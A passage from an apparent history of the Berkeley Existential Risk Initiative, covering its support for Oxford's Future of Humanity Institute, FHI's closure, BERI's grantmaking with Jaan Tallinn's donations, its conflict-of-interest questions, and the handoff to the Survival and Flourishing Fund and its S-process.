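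Visa rules are a harder limit on BERI's help. A foreign researcher who needs a work visa usually has to find an employer with a sponsor licence from the British Home Office. Oxford and Cambridge have such licences, but a small American charity without a British office could hardly get one. It could not hire foreign doctoral students as freelancers either, because a British student visa forbids self-employment. BERI could pay for a visa fee or flight, but that would not help a researcher without a sponsor.

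BERI raised its money in dollars but had to pay British suppliers and staff in pounds. A promise of £40,000 cost about $56,000 at the early 2018 rate of $1.40 to the pound, and $48,000 at $1.20, close to the rate in March 2020. The pound's fall helped BERI, but a charity that promises a year's salary in another currency needs a reserve in case the rate moves the other way.

Supporting the groups through BERI has a tax advantage for American donors, who can deduct a gift to BERI but generally not one made directly to a foreign university. This is why Oxford and Cambridge each have an American charity that collects donations for them. However, BERI would pay 20% value added tax, the British sales tax, on a computer from an Oxford shop, and probably could not reclaim it because BERI is a charity with no business in Britain.

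These obstacles would have pushed BERI towards jobs it could pay for individually, such as editing a paper or designing a website. BERI could put an engineer in the lab at Berkeley for a year, but a similar arrangement at Oxford would have involved British payroll, possibly a visa, and the consent of the faculty whose offices the engineer would use. FHI already had poor relations with that faculty.

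### The dispute at Oxford

Sandberg, a researcher at FHI for most of its existence, describes its last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit, the Oxford, equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. FHI needed that many emails to get a small grant into its account within the faculty after both the funder and the university had approved it. At two minutes an email, this comes to about ten hours.

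Hiring was a bigger problem than payments. FHI's hiring panels included members of the faculty from outside the institute, who wanted publications they could recognise. FHI existed to mix disciplines, but found it nearly impossible to arrange a senior post for someone whose discipline belonged to another faculty. Sandberg also blames the preference for conventional academic careers for FHI's inability, in some cases, to hire people from under-represented groups.

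In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. FHI had plenty of money at the time, but much of it depended on hiring, because Open Philanthropy had made part of its large grant conditional on FHI's finding people to hire. Open Philanthropy's record of the grant, last updated in January 2021, lists $12.25 million as committed, roughly 70% of the maximum. Sandberg says a large part of the grant went unspent, first because the faculty had too little administrative capacity for hiring and then because of the freezes.

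The institute shrank as contracts ran out. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Many junior researchers left too. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

That is FHI's side, and Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. He does accept that FHI was partly to blame. Under the heading "Where we failed", he writes that it put too little effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with its faculty, and that it made serious missteps because it misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. It also kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions carry some weight because he had reason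 to leave them out of what he calls an epitaph.

Oxford has said little in public about its reasons, so the fullest case for the faculty comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI for four years from 2011. He thinks Oxford's administration was poor and at times behaved very badly, but was no worse on the whole than one would expect of a very old institution with more than 10,000 employees. Bostrom knew what it was like and chose to stay, and he benefited from its reputation. Ó hÉigeartaigh says Bostrom was also stubborn about many unimportant things, "from expensive cups to fonts", and refused to follow procedures that would have hardly hindered FHI's research. He says these fights used up the goodwill that FHI needed for more serious disagreements.

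Ó hÉigeartaigh's best evidence is an episode from his first months, when people at FHI regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the administrator once a month to go through FHI's plans. Nearly all of them turned out to be possible, though sometimes FHI had to follow a process it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. Its earlier neglect had caused the administrator a lot of extra work. Afterwards the administrator regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and one Easter Monday he used Oxford's authority to help a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport with a visa problem.

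This story counts against FHI, but it dates from when the institute was small, before any freeze. Ó hÉigeartaigh expects that by the later years the friction had gone too far for such a fix. He also admits that his own frustration may colour his judgment, and says that Carrick Flynn, another former staff member, appears to disagree with him. Both accounts are compatible with the faculty having been slow and restrictive and FHI having handled it badly, and each probably made the other worse.

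### What an outside charity cannot supply

BERI existed to solve some of the kinds of problems FHI had. If a donor had given BERI the money that the 308 emails were about, BERI could have paid for things FHI wanted, such as a laptop or a workshop, within days. It could also have found FHI an editor or an event planner without consulting an appointment panel.

BERI could not have ended the freeze. It could have matched or exceeded a university salary, but a researcher it paid would still have been a guest at Oxford. A university post also brings the right to apply for research grants as a member of the university, access to its systems, usually the standing to supervise students and, for foreigners, often a visa. Only the university can grant these things, and it normally does so through the department that will be responsible for the person.

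BERI's developer could take over CHAI's website because the job only required someone's time. FHI lost the ability to update its own site in 2022, for reasons Sandberg does not give. A contractor could have helped if FHI no longer had anyone who knew how to update the site, but not if FHI had lost access to pages on the university's servers. Sandberg's report also includes a photograph of the nap room in FHI's new building. Regulations kept members from using the room, a problem BERI could not have solved by buying beds.

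BERI could in principle have employed the researchers whom FHI could not hire, and donors could have sent BERI the money that FHI was unable to spend. It is unclear whether any of this happened. FHI's last offices were in a building it shared with several non-profits, so people with different employers already worked side by side there. The arrangement would have worked best for researchers who already had the right to live in Britain and did not need a university title. For a young academic hoping for a permanent post, a few years employed by an unfamiliar American charity would have looked worse on a CV than the same years at Oxford.

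BERI could also help with hiring in a more modest way, by paying a candidate for two months of work on a real project before FHI asks the faculty for a post. Sandberg says that it is practically impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, so FHI gave people contracts of two or three years and let them lapse if the match was poor. It offered an extension to perhaps 30% of those it appointed. This is an expensive way to try people out, particularly if the faculty has to approve every appointment. FHI could learn a good deal about a candidate from the two months of work, though the faculty would still have to approve the post.

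The governance team left the university altogether, which let it hire whom it liked, and Sandberg considers it a great success. Bostrom seems to have understood well what a group loses by leaving. In a 2018 poem he complained of Oxford's "thousand meetings, thousand emails, thousand rules", but added that the same inefficiency left hiding places in which an odd institute like his could grow. The university's name had also helped FHI in its early days, when its subjects sounded eccentric. By 2021 AI governance was respectable enough not to need it. BERI lets groups like this stay at a university while avoiding some of its procedures, but this is not enough when the university objects to the group's growth itself.

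### Is it right to work around a university?

A service like BERI's may leave bad rules in place. If researchers with generous donors stop using a slow purchasing office, the office gets fewer complaints, and researchers without that help, such as historians, wait as long as before. Bypassing the office can also damage relations with its staff. In 2011, FHI neglected procedure, which made extra work for the head of administration, and he was less helpful until somebody talked to him.

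Researchers cannot wait for reform. A doctoral student with a paper due in three weeks will not improve Oxford's payment system by then, and neither will her supervisor. Even at its peak, FHI had about 40 people in a university with more than 10,000 employees. Most of its researchers had contracts of two or three years, and someone who arrived in 2019 on a three-year contract would have seen it run out during the freeze, whatever the university decided later. Ó hÉigeartaigh learned how to use the existing process, but the monthly meetings did not reform it.

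For purchases and short jobs, the reply seems right. Rules on spending public or donated money exist to protect that money, so they serve no purpose when a charity spends its own funds on an illustrator. The historians are no worse off. BERI might even improve relations by removing small causes of dispute. For example, if Bostrom wanted expensive cups, an outside charity could have bought them without involving the faculty.

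The objection is much stronger when it concerns people. A faculty that stops an institute from hiring may be wrong, but it has made a decision about its own size and responsibilities, and it will deal with the consequences if a project goes badly or a researcher misbehaves on its premises. An institute that then fills its rooms with staff on a charity's payroll is defying that decision, and the faculty would probably see it that way, which could have hastened the closure.

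BERI also cannot replace the monthly meetings. Sandberg advises anyone starting another FHI to find "friendly local translators and bridgebuilders", meaning people who can help a strange institute and its university understand each other. Such a person has to stay for years and know whom to ask, even on Easter Monday. BERI could pay that person's salary, but an institute used to solving its problems through BERI may never notice that it needs one.

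## Grants made with Jaan Tallinn's money, 2017 to 2019

In its 2017 application to Open Philanthropy, BERI (2017) described its support for researchers as administrative, logistical, technical and "occasionally financial". Financial support became the largest part that December, when Jaan Tallinn gave BERI about $5 million to pass on as grants. This was roughly twelve times what Open Philanthropy had given BERI in July for its own staff and CHAI's contractors. Critch, who had planned to spend one day a week on BERI, now had to help decide which other charities should receive several million dollars.

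### Why Tallinn gave through BERI

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped write Skype, the internet calling service that eBay bought in 2005. He has since invested in technology companies. He credits essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with convincing him that advanced AI could be dangerous. After helping found CSER at Cambridge, he and four others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies and funds research on them.

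Tallinn could have given money to such groups himself, but giving away a few million dollars a year is a job for a small staff. Someone has to find each charity, ask what it would do with, say, $100,000, check its legal status, write an agreement, send the money and ask a year later what happened. BERI already had an operations manager and, in Critch, someone who knew many of the people asking for money.

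Tallinn could also have set up his own foundation. Under American law, a private foundation has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, and the tax authority must approve its selection procedure before it can give individuals grants to study or do research. Neither rule applied to BERI, which is a public charity. The tax deduction probably mattered little to Tallinn, since he lives in Estonia and an American deduction helps only people who owe American tax.

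Giving through BERI may also have helped recipients remain public charities. To keep that status, an American non-profit usually has to show that about a third of its income over five years comes from the public, and under the most common test any one donor's gifts count only up to 2% of the total. Suppose a charity raises $8 million in five years, including $800,000 from Tallinn. Only $160,000 of his gift counts as public support. If another public charity gives the same $800,000, all of it counts, unless the original donor earmarked the money for that recipient. A charity that depends on a few rich supporters can therefore keep its status more easily with a grant from BERI than with a gift from Tallinn, provided that BERI really decides who gets the money.

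The price for Tallinn was legal control. He could recommend a recipient, but BERI's board had to be free to refuse.

### The grants to organisations

BERI announced its grants programme on September 25, 2017, with $100,000 each for MIRI and FLI. According to Timelines Wiki, FLI received another $50,000 in October. In November BERI approved $20,000 for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society for AI researchers, towards a conference on AI and ethics. In December it gave $100,000 to MIRI's year-end fundraiser and $100,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills.

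The largest of these early grants was $800,000, which BERI awarded to CFAR in January 2018 to help it buy a permanent venue for its workshops. In February or March, BERI granted CFAR another $100,000 for a new version of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and granted $5,000 for an AAAI symposium.

| Recipient | 2017 | January to March 2018 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
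| MIRI | $200,000 | none | $200,000 |
| FLI | $150,000 | none | $150,000 |
| AAAI | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| All four | $470,000 | $905,000 | $1,375,000 |

BERI awarded $270,000 in grants from September to November, before it received Tallinn's $5 million. It had only about $50,000 of its own before the summer and had promised Open Philanthropy's money to its staff and to CHAI, so somebody else must have paid for these grants. Tallinn is the obvious guess, though it could have been another donor.

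The money mattered much more to some recipients than to others. MIRI (2018) named BERI among the largest donors to a fundraiser that brought in $2.5 million from 341 people and organisations, but BERI's $100,000 was only 4% of the total, and MIRI would have managed without it. The $800,000 venue grant could well have decided whether CFAR bought a property, because CFAR was close to being able to buy one but was still short of money.

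It was also the hardest of the grants to judge in advance. CFAR's supporters argued that its workshops brought able people into AI safety, where capable researchers were scarce. A permanent venue would save CFAR from having to find and rent a space for each workshop. But it would improve humanity's long-term prospects only if it led to more or better workshops, the workshops changed what people did with their careers, and those careers lowered the risk. MIRI and FLI, by contrast, worked on the risks directly. If the workshops disappointed, though, CFAR could sell the building and recover much of its value, which would not be possible with money spent on salaries.

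BERI made the grant as general support, so CFAR could use the money for something else if the purchase fell through. This flexibility helps the recipient but makes it harder for the funder to know later what it paid for.

Only totals are available for the grants after March 2018. Intellispect, a website that compiles charities' tax returns, reports a total of 18 grants worth $5,923,837 from 2018 to 2022, apparently all to organisations. BERI probably used about $2 million of this to set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019, when it stopped handling Tallinn's donations. Another $900,000 went to CFAR in early 2018, and BERI granted $91,121 in 2022. The remaining thirteen or fourteen grants total about $2.9 million. Some of them may date from 2020 or 2021 and be unrelated to Tallinn.

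Including the $470,000 from 2017, BERI passed on at most about $6.4 million to other organisations over the six years, so the table covers roughly a fifth of the money. In total, the grants were several times larger than the roughly $1 million BERI had spent by 2020 on its main work of supporting university groups.

### Who proposed and who approved

BERI's board was responsible for the charity's grants and had the final say on them. How proposals reached the board is less clear. Milan Griffes (2019), in *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, reproduces a notice in which BERI described Critch as "instrumental" in making the grants and said it expected him to go on advising Tallinn afterwards. Most likely, Critch investigated and recommended grants, Tallinn gave his opinion, and the board voted. If so, Critch was advising Tallinn while serving as executive director of the charity that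 was supposed to decide independently of Tallinn's wishes.

It is convenient, and not unusual, for a donor who gives $5 million to a charity with a handful of part-time staff to talk to its director about where the money should go. But a board has little reason to look hard at a proposal that both its director and its largest donor already favour.

BERI published activity updates on its blog, often monthly, that listed the recipients and amounts of its grants. In November 2017 it also held two "meet-and-greet" events, one in Berkeley and one online, where people could ask its staff questions.

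On December 9, 2018, Critch published an EA Forum post titled *Seeking information on three potential grantee organizations*. Most grantmakers check references privately. By asking in public, Critch could hear from people outside the circle he otherwise relied on, including any who had worked for one of the three organizations and left unhappy.

The people with the most damaging information about a charity are the least likely to post it on a public forum, because in a small field they may need the charity's goodwill later. The EA Forum's entry on BERI lists the request with no comments. Critch may have received private replies, which would be the sensible way to answer.

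### The BERI Support Fund

In January 2018, a month after Tallinn's gift, BERI set up a second charity, the BERI Support Fund. Timelines Wiki describes the fund as a way to increase oversight of the grantmaking, to which its compiler, Issa Rice, added "(how?)".

The fund was a supporting organization, a charity whose legal purpose is to support another named charity, in this case BERI. Under US tax law it was Type I, meaning that BERI controlled it much as a parent company controls a subsidiary. BERI's directors could choose a majority of the fund's board.

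The fund's tax return for 2018, which Siviq reproduces on its website of non-profit data, partly answers Rice's question. The fund had a board of three, with Critch as president, McKenzie Ashkie as treasurer and Raymond Arnold as secretary, and kept minutes of its meetings. Directors and officers had to sign a statement every year that they had read the conflict-of-interest policy and would comply with it, and to disclose financial interests and family relationships where the policy required. A grant would therefore need the agreement of at least one person besides Critch, and there would be a written record.

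The fund's founding purpose allowed it to benefit BERI and other public charities with compatible aims. The other charities could not be ones that a donor to the fund, or anyone related to that donor in the legal sense, controlled "directly or indirectly".

Oversight of the fund was weaker than it looks on paper. Critch ran both BERI and the fund. BERI's staff did most of the fund's administration, and its finance manager helped to prepare the fund's tax return. The fund reported all three board members as independent, although Ashkie had received $13,079 from a related organisation, presumably BERI. That payment would probably disqualify Ashkie under the tax form's usual definition. The sum is small and the entry may be a mistake, but it means that only Arnold had no working role at BERI. The three board members together reported spending about an hour a week on the fund.

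Besides oversight, the fund may have been created to protect BERI's status as a public charity. BERI had to pass the same public-support test as the charities it gave to. If it raised $8 million in five years and $5 million of this came from Tallinn, only the first $160,000 of his gift would count as public support. BERI could then be classed as a private foundation and become subject to the stricter rules it had been useful to him for avoiding. The fund, as a supporting organization, did not have to pass the test because it took its status from the charity it supported, so large gifts to it would not affect BERI's own figures. BERI was new and had some years before the test applied, but the fund was created right after the $5 million gift, which fits this explanation well.

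The fund received one large gift in 2018, unspecified "in-kind property" worth $1,532,801. It sold the property at a loss of $19,423 and ended the year with $1,509,694. The public version of the return omits the donor's name. Tallinn is again the most likely source, since the fund reported raising money in Europe. The fund also reported a gift from a related organisation, so BERI may have passed on something that Tallinn had given it.

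The fund paid no grants that year. It told the tax authority that it had begun some investigations but finished none. Critch's request for information about three organisations, which appeared in the last weeks of that year, may have been part of those investigations. BERI closed the fund in 2022. Any oversight the fund added cannot have affected the grants in the table, because it paid for none of them.

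### Computing grants and the round for individuals

On December 1, 2017, BERI also announced an experimental programme of computing grants to help researchers directly. Testing an AI method can require a lot of rented computing time, which a student without a research budget may have no way to pay for. The programme extended what BERI already did for CHAI, but Timelines Wiki lists no award under it in the following four months, and it is unclear whether the experiment led to anything.

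The round for individuals was much larger. BERI opened it in June 2018 under the name "Project Grants", with $750,000 to spend, and looked for people whose work would need less oversight than a typical contractor's. Grantees received the money based on an application, whereas BERI's usual practice was a two-month trial.

The maximum grant was proportional to the time a person worked. Someone working full-time could receive up to $300,000 a year, of which at most $150,000 could be pay and the rest was for expenses. For someone working two days a week, the limits were $120,000 and $60,000. BERI offered to keep part of the grant and spend it on the project on the grantee's behalf, somewhat as it did for university groups, so that the grantee would not receive that part as income.

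BERI expected many applicants to have jobs already. An applicant could not commit more than 50 hours a week to BERI and other employers combined, so someone with a 40-hour job would usually have to negotiate shorter hours and get the employer's agreement in writing. Employers also often own what their staff invent. If the employer was a university or a public charity, BERI gave up all claims to the work, because it was glad for such places to build up knowledge about existential risk. It did not do this for companies, so a company's employee had to bring an offer on ownership from the company for the selection committee to consider. That is a lot to ask of an employer for a side project, and the rule probably kept out some of the people with the best technical skills.

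BERI could ask for the money back if a grantee failed, had not made a strong effort and had learned little of value. A reader of the announcement objected that this undermined the point of the scheme, because people take on risky projects when they feel financially secure, and they won't feel secure if they might have to return the funds in 6 or 12 months. BERI replied that it thought it was very unlikely to ask for money back, and that it expected several projects to fail. It offered nervous grantees monthly or quarterly check-ins, or an agreement in advance about what would count as a strong effort. This was a reasonable answer, though grantees would have had to know to ask for these arrangements.

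A committee would rank the applications and fund them from the top until the money ran out. BERI kept the members anonymous and required at least three, each with a year or more of experience in leadership, management or research at an institution concerned with humanity's long-term survival. At least 21% had to come from outside BERI, which meant one outsider on a committee of three or four and two on a committee of five. The committee ended up with three members, so people from BERI could have held two of the three votes.

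According to *Project Grants Program*, a listing on Grantable, a website for grant applicants, BERI received 55 applications and made 18 awards of between $1,900 and $150,000, totaling $799,465. This was about $49,000 over budget, which BERI had said it might allow if the applications were good. The awards funded work ranging from AI safety research and policy to forecasting websites and "circling", a group conversation exercise that BERI's grantees hoped would help people in the field trust each other.

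The three reviewers spent about 77 hours in all, which is 84 minutes per application, or 28 minutes per reviewer if each of them read everything. That is ample for a $1,900 grant. It would be thin for $150,000, but the reviewers presumably spent less time on hopeless applications and more on the expensive ones. They also contacted referees and consulted advisers. One of their criteria was what would happen if BERI did not fund the project, which Nick Beckstead had admitted to not checking much when he made the first grant to BERI.

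The committee could only recommend grants. Its recommendations went to the First Grant Fund Committee and then to BERI's board, so each grant to an individual passed through three groups. These grants averaged about $44,000, and no procedure as elaborate is on record for CFAR's $800,000.

According to the notice Griffes reproduced, Tallinn paid for an individual grants competition that BERI ran in autumn 2018. That competition was probably this round, because BERI planned to start notifying winners at the end of August. BERI finished administering its last individual grants in 2022.

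### Ties between the givers and the recipients

Three charities with ties to Tallinn or Critch received $1.35 million of the $1.375 million in the table. Tallinn had co-founded FLI, which received $150,000, and Critch had co-founded CFAR, which received $1 million. Critch had also worked for MIRI, which received two $100,000 grants before it announced his move to CHAI. The remaining $25,000 went to AAAI, the only recipient without such a tie. The later grants may have been spread more widely.

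Tallinn's tie to FLI is the less worrying of the two, because he could have sent FLI the money himself if BERI had turned it down. Going through BERI gave FLI a small advantage under the public-support test, but only if the choice was BERI's own, which an outsider cannot check. The clause in the Support Fund's purposes would not have settled the matter, because such rules apply only to control. Tallinn was one of FLI's five founders and probably did not control it in the legal sense, so the fund could properly have paid FLI even if he had a great deal of influence over it and affection for it.

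Critch was helping to direct Tallinn's money to CFAR, an organisation he had helped to build. Even if he gained nothing from the grants, this could have biased his judgment, since people tend to think well of projects they started and of friends who still run them. In April 2018, three months after the venue grant, CFAR's Anna Salamon joined BERI as a volunteer to manage a new project, the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative, which BERI announced without any specific plans. Her role shows how closely the two charities' leaders worked together, though nothing about it suggests a quid pro quo.

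Tallinn presumably knew all this, and it may have been why he chose BERI. In 2017 only a few charities worked on existential risk, and nearly everyone able to judge them had worked for one, founded one or shared an office with one. A grantmaker from outside the field would have had no conflicts but would have needed advice from people like Critch. This defence seems enough for the grants to MIRI and FLI, since both were among the best-known organisations in the field and a neutral grantmaker with $5 million to spend on existential risk would probably have given them something.

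The case is weaker for the $800,000. A neutral grantmaker might have compared CFAR's building with other ways to draw talented people into AI safety, such as scholarships. CFAR's co-founder was not the best person to make that comparison, though he may still have been right about the building.

BERI's bylaws include a conflict-of-interest policy, but the governing documents it lists don't include minutes or votes, so readers can't tell from them whether Critch stepped aside when his board considered CFAR. The Support Fund's yearly disclosures went to the fund itself, so they didn't inform the public either. A sentence beside each announcement, such as "Andrew Critch co-founded this organisation and did not vote on the grant", would have been easy to add.

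The committee that reviewed grants to individuals raised a different problem because its members were anonymous. Anonymity protects reviewers from lobbying and resentful applicants, but it also keeps outsiders from noticing conflicts of interest, such as a reviewer sharing a house with a grantee. This was a real possibility in Berkeley's small AI safety community. BERI knew who the reviewers were and could have asked them to declare such ties, but outsiders had to trust that it did.

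Critch had thought carefully about trust. The first of his two essays on "deserving trust" uses Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A predictor who is almost never wrong offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. He has put $1 million in the closed box only if he expects you to leave the $1,000. In the version with transparent boxes, you can see the million before you choose. Taking both then looks safe, but the predictor fills the box only for someone who would still leave the $1,000.

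A donor can be compared to the predictor. Once BERI had Tallinn's $5 million, it could have favoured its friends with little fear of being caught, and a donor who judges character well gives only to people who wouldn't do that. In his second essay, Critch wrote that he wanted to know "for myself" that he and his colleagues deserved the trust that societies and institutions had placed in them. His October post on growth and ethics, published a month after the first grants, drew on both essays.

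Only Critch could judge whether he met the standard of deserving trust. The standard is demanding, and in one way better than compliance with a policy, since a person can sign every disclosure form and still give money to friends. But conflict-of-interest rules exist for people who cannot see into the director's mind, and for people who sincerely but wrongly believe they are being fair. An essay on deserving trust helps neither group unless it leads to more disclosure, which it did to some extent at BERI. BERI published its grants as it made them, and Critch asked strangers for information about three possible grantees.

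BERI's accounts are another check, but they are incomplete. Its list of financial statements includes an audit for 2017, nothing for 2018, and only a review, which is less thorough than an audit, for 2019. This is probably because California requires a charity to have an audit only when its yearly income reaches $2 million, and Tallinn's $5 million gift arrived in December 2017. The 2017 audit would have covered that gift, but BERI paid most of its grants to other organisations later.

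## The move of Tallinn's grantmaking to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

In the summer of 2019, BERI announced in a short notice on its website that it would stop choosing charities for Tallinn's money. It planned to hand this work to one or more teams separate from BERI, and Critch would oversee the change. Griffes copied the notice to the EA Forum on August 27, 2019, so BERI published it on or before that day.

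The plan covered only grants to charities. BERI kept the individual grants tied to its collaborations with research groups. It had not decided whether to ask Tallinn to fund another open competition like the one in autumn 2018. BERI understood that Tallinn would keep funding work on existential risk through other grantmakers, but it did not name any.

BERI's notice included no reason for the change, so any explanation is a guess. The simplest is that the grants had become too much for BERI's few part-time staff, who also had to support the university groups. Critch also stepped down as executive director about six months later. If he already planned to leave, it made sense to move work that depended on Tallinn's trust in him before a successor arrived.

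BERI also needed money for its own work, and Tallinn was an obvious person to ask. But while it helped decide where his donations went, it would have been competing for that money with groups it recommended, such as CFAR. Moving the grants elsewhere let BERI ask him for funding openly.

Critch's ties to recipients such as CFAR are a less likely motive for the move, since BERI expected him to keep advising Tallinn afterward. But Tallinn may have wanted more than one adviser. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong and helped design the new fund's method, later said in *podcast austin and oli on funding and incubating projects* that he would like a funding system that "requires less trust" and doesn't make each donor build a foundation.

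### The first three rounds

Critch set up the new grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Tallinn's support. BERI's organizational grants programme gave it about $2 million in 2019, according to the fund. Tallinn had donated that money to BERI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a donor-advised fund under its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large charity that manages such accounts for many donors. Foundations of this kind usually check that a recipient is a genuine charity and let the adviser judge the merits of its work, so BERI's board probably made its last big decision about Tallinn's money when it approved the $2 million.

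The first round, in September 2019, produced six grants totaling $880,000. The largest were $280,000 for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, and $260,000 for LessWrong, which CFAR received on the site's behalf. CFAR got another $110,000 for itself.

The fund planned to give $1 million to $2 million in the last quarter of 2019, and the round came to $2.01 million for 20 recipients. The fund recommended $920,000 from its own account, and Tallinn was to pay the other $1.09 million. For early 2020, the fund planned to give $0.8 million to $1.5 million, but the round reached $1.82 million, partly because Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, had joined as a funder.

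The fund spread its money more widely than BERI had in its early grants, which went almost entirely to charities with ties to Tallinn or Critch. In the last quarter of 2019, the recipients with clear ties were CFAR, CSER and a project hosted by MIRI, which together received $370,000, or 18% of the total, though some of the others may have had less visible ties. The round also supported a broader range of work, with grants to a longevity research institute, an environmental law group and a meditation project.

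Only charities could receive grants. Universities qualified, and a project without charity status could apply if a charity hosted it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) still included this rule. Individuals could sometimes benefit too. In early 2020, Tallinn agreed to give Johns Hopkins University $30,000 so that Milan Griffes, who had posted BERI's notice, could take a master's degree in mental health.

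The founding money was soon spent. The first two rounds drew up to $1.8 million from the account, and by the end of 2020 the fund had recommended about $2.9 million from it, so someone must have added money. The fund has listed no grants from the account since then. Tallinn and other donors pay for the grants, while the fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects applications and organises their evaluation.

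### How the S-process works

The method for dividing the money is called the S-process, where S stands for simulation. Critch, Tallinn and Habryka developed it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In each round the funders agree on six people, known as recommenders, to read the applications. Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar to each applicant would do, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant receives more. The funders rate the recommenders in a similar way, according to how much they want to rely on each one's judgment.

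Software then simulates spending the money in steps of $1,000. At each step, a funder's money goes to the recommender the funder currently rates highest, then to the applicant that recommender currently rates highest. The ratings fall as recommenders and applicants receive more money. The recommenders meet several times to argue about the applicants and change their ratings before the result becomes final.

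Suppose a funder has $200,000 and relies equally on two recommenders, Ann and Ben, so each directs $100,000. A research lab and a training workshop have applied. The recommenders give these values to an extra dollar, and each value falls in a straight line:

| Applicant | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 10 at first, 0 once it has $200,000 | 4 at first, 0 once it has $200,000 |
| Workshop | 0 throughout | 8 at first, 0 once it has $100,000 |

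Ann gives every $1,000 to the lab. Ben starts with the workshop. By the time each has given about $67,000, Ben's value for the workshop's next dollar has fallen to 2.7, the same as his value for the lab's. From there he divides his money between them. The workshop ends up with $80,000 and the lab with $120,000, of which $20,000 comes from Ben.

If the fund had averaged the two sets of scores, the workshop would have received only about $53,000. If both recommenders had to approve each grant, it would have received nothing. The S-process is designed to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about. Ann would also gain nothing by multiplying all her scores by 100, which would raise the lab's from 10 to 1,000, because the software compares her scores only with each other.

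The funder's ratings matter a great deal. If Ann directed $150,000 and Ben $50,000, the lab would get $150,000 and the workshop $50,000.

The method also rewards applicants who ask for a lot. Suppose the workshop convinces Ben that it could use $200,000 instead of $100,000, while the value he assigns to its first dollar stays at 8. The value he assigns to each further dollar now falls half as fast, so he gives the workshop his whole $100,000, which is $20,000 more than before. Recommenders who notice this can correct for it by adjusting the shape of the curve.

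The first round the fund announced as an S-process round took place in the last quarter of 2019, when the fund still did the calculations in a spreadsheet. Its current list of S-process grants also includes the September round, so it may have used some version of the method a few months earlier.

### The S-process and BERI's board

When BERI made the grants, a majority of its board could block any of them, and a majority of the committee that reviewed the 2018 grants to individuals could block any of those. In the S-process, a recommender who remains convinced can direct money to an applicant even if most of the other recommenders argue against it.

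The fund at first limited this freedom by giving each recommender a veto. But the veto only kept a grant off the group's officially endorsed list, and a funder who liked the applicant could still pay for it, according to the fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). The *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) reports that the recommenders then voted unanimously to abolish the veto. The announcement for the second half of 2020 includes the veto again, either because the next group restored it or because somebody reused the older text.

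The move also gave Tallinn more formal control over his donations. BERI's board could refuse his suggestions, but in the S-process he helps choose the recommenders, rates them and has the final say over his own money. The new process probably also exposed him to more disagreement, because six people had to rate every serious application numerically, whereas Critch and a small board had previously talked to him about one charity at a time.

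Responsibility for a bad grant is harder to assign under the S-process than when a board votes and can be asked why. An S-process grant may combine money from three recommenders and two funders, some of whom thought little of the recipient. The fund's announcements list recipients and amounts without giving reasons, though recommenders may publish their own notes if they protect the identities of anonymous colleagues and the privacy of applicants.

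The Survival and Flourishing Fund also names the recommenders who agree to be named, which BERI did not do for its 2018 committee. It named five of the six in late 2019, four in early 2020 and two in late 2020. Naming them lets outsiders see conflicts of interest. In early 2020, for example, Habryka was a recommender in the round that gave LessWrong $430,000, more than any other applicant received. The announcement does not show whether other recommenders gave LessWrong the high scores. By late 2021, recommenders declared their conflicts at the start of a round and could not direct money to an applicant with whom they had one.

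### BERI as an applicant

BERI received nothing in the two 2019 rounds. Its first grant came in early 2020, when Tallinn gave $20,000 for its work with CSER. Critch was a recommender in that round and still BERI's president, though the sum was too small to matter much. More followed:

| Round | For BERI's work with | From Tallinn | From McCaleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | CSER | $20,000 | none |
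| Late 2020 | general support | $247,000 | none |
| Early 2021 | FHI | $478,000 | $17,000 |
| Early 2021 | a Stanford programme | $333,000 | $14,000 |
| Early 2021 | Centre for the Governance of AI | $253,000 | $17,000 |
| Early 2021 | CSER | $37,000 | none |
| Late 2021 | CHAI | $248,000 | $250,000 |
| Total | | $1,616,000 | $298,000 |

CHAI described the late 2020 grant as money for BERI's work with CHAI, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists it as general support. The same document lists the grant to CHAI through the university as $779,000, while CHAI announced $799,000, so one of the figures is probably a typing error.

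In the early 2021 round, BERI received $495,000 to support FHI at Oxford. FHI's faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising the year before. The grant was several times what BERI could have spent there each year before 2020. BERI may have used the money to pay people FHI could no longer hire, but the fund describes the purpose only as general support. BERI also received $270,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which left Oxford that year. By the next round, another charity was receiving the centre's money.

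CSER depended on BERI much less. Between 2019 and 2021 the fund recommended $255,000 for CSER through Cambridge and $57,000 through BERI.

The EA Forum's entry on BERI gives a total of over $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by July 2022. The figure seems to come from BERI itself, since a user called "sawyer", presumably Sawyer Bernath, edited these numbers on July 20 (EA Forum, 2022). The table adds up to $1.914 million. The EA Forum's figure would fit the table if it left out the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose money BERI may only have been holding, but also if it counted only Tallinn's column.

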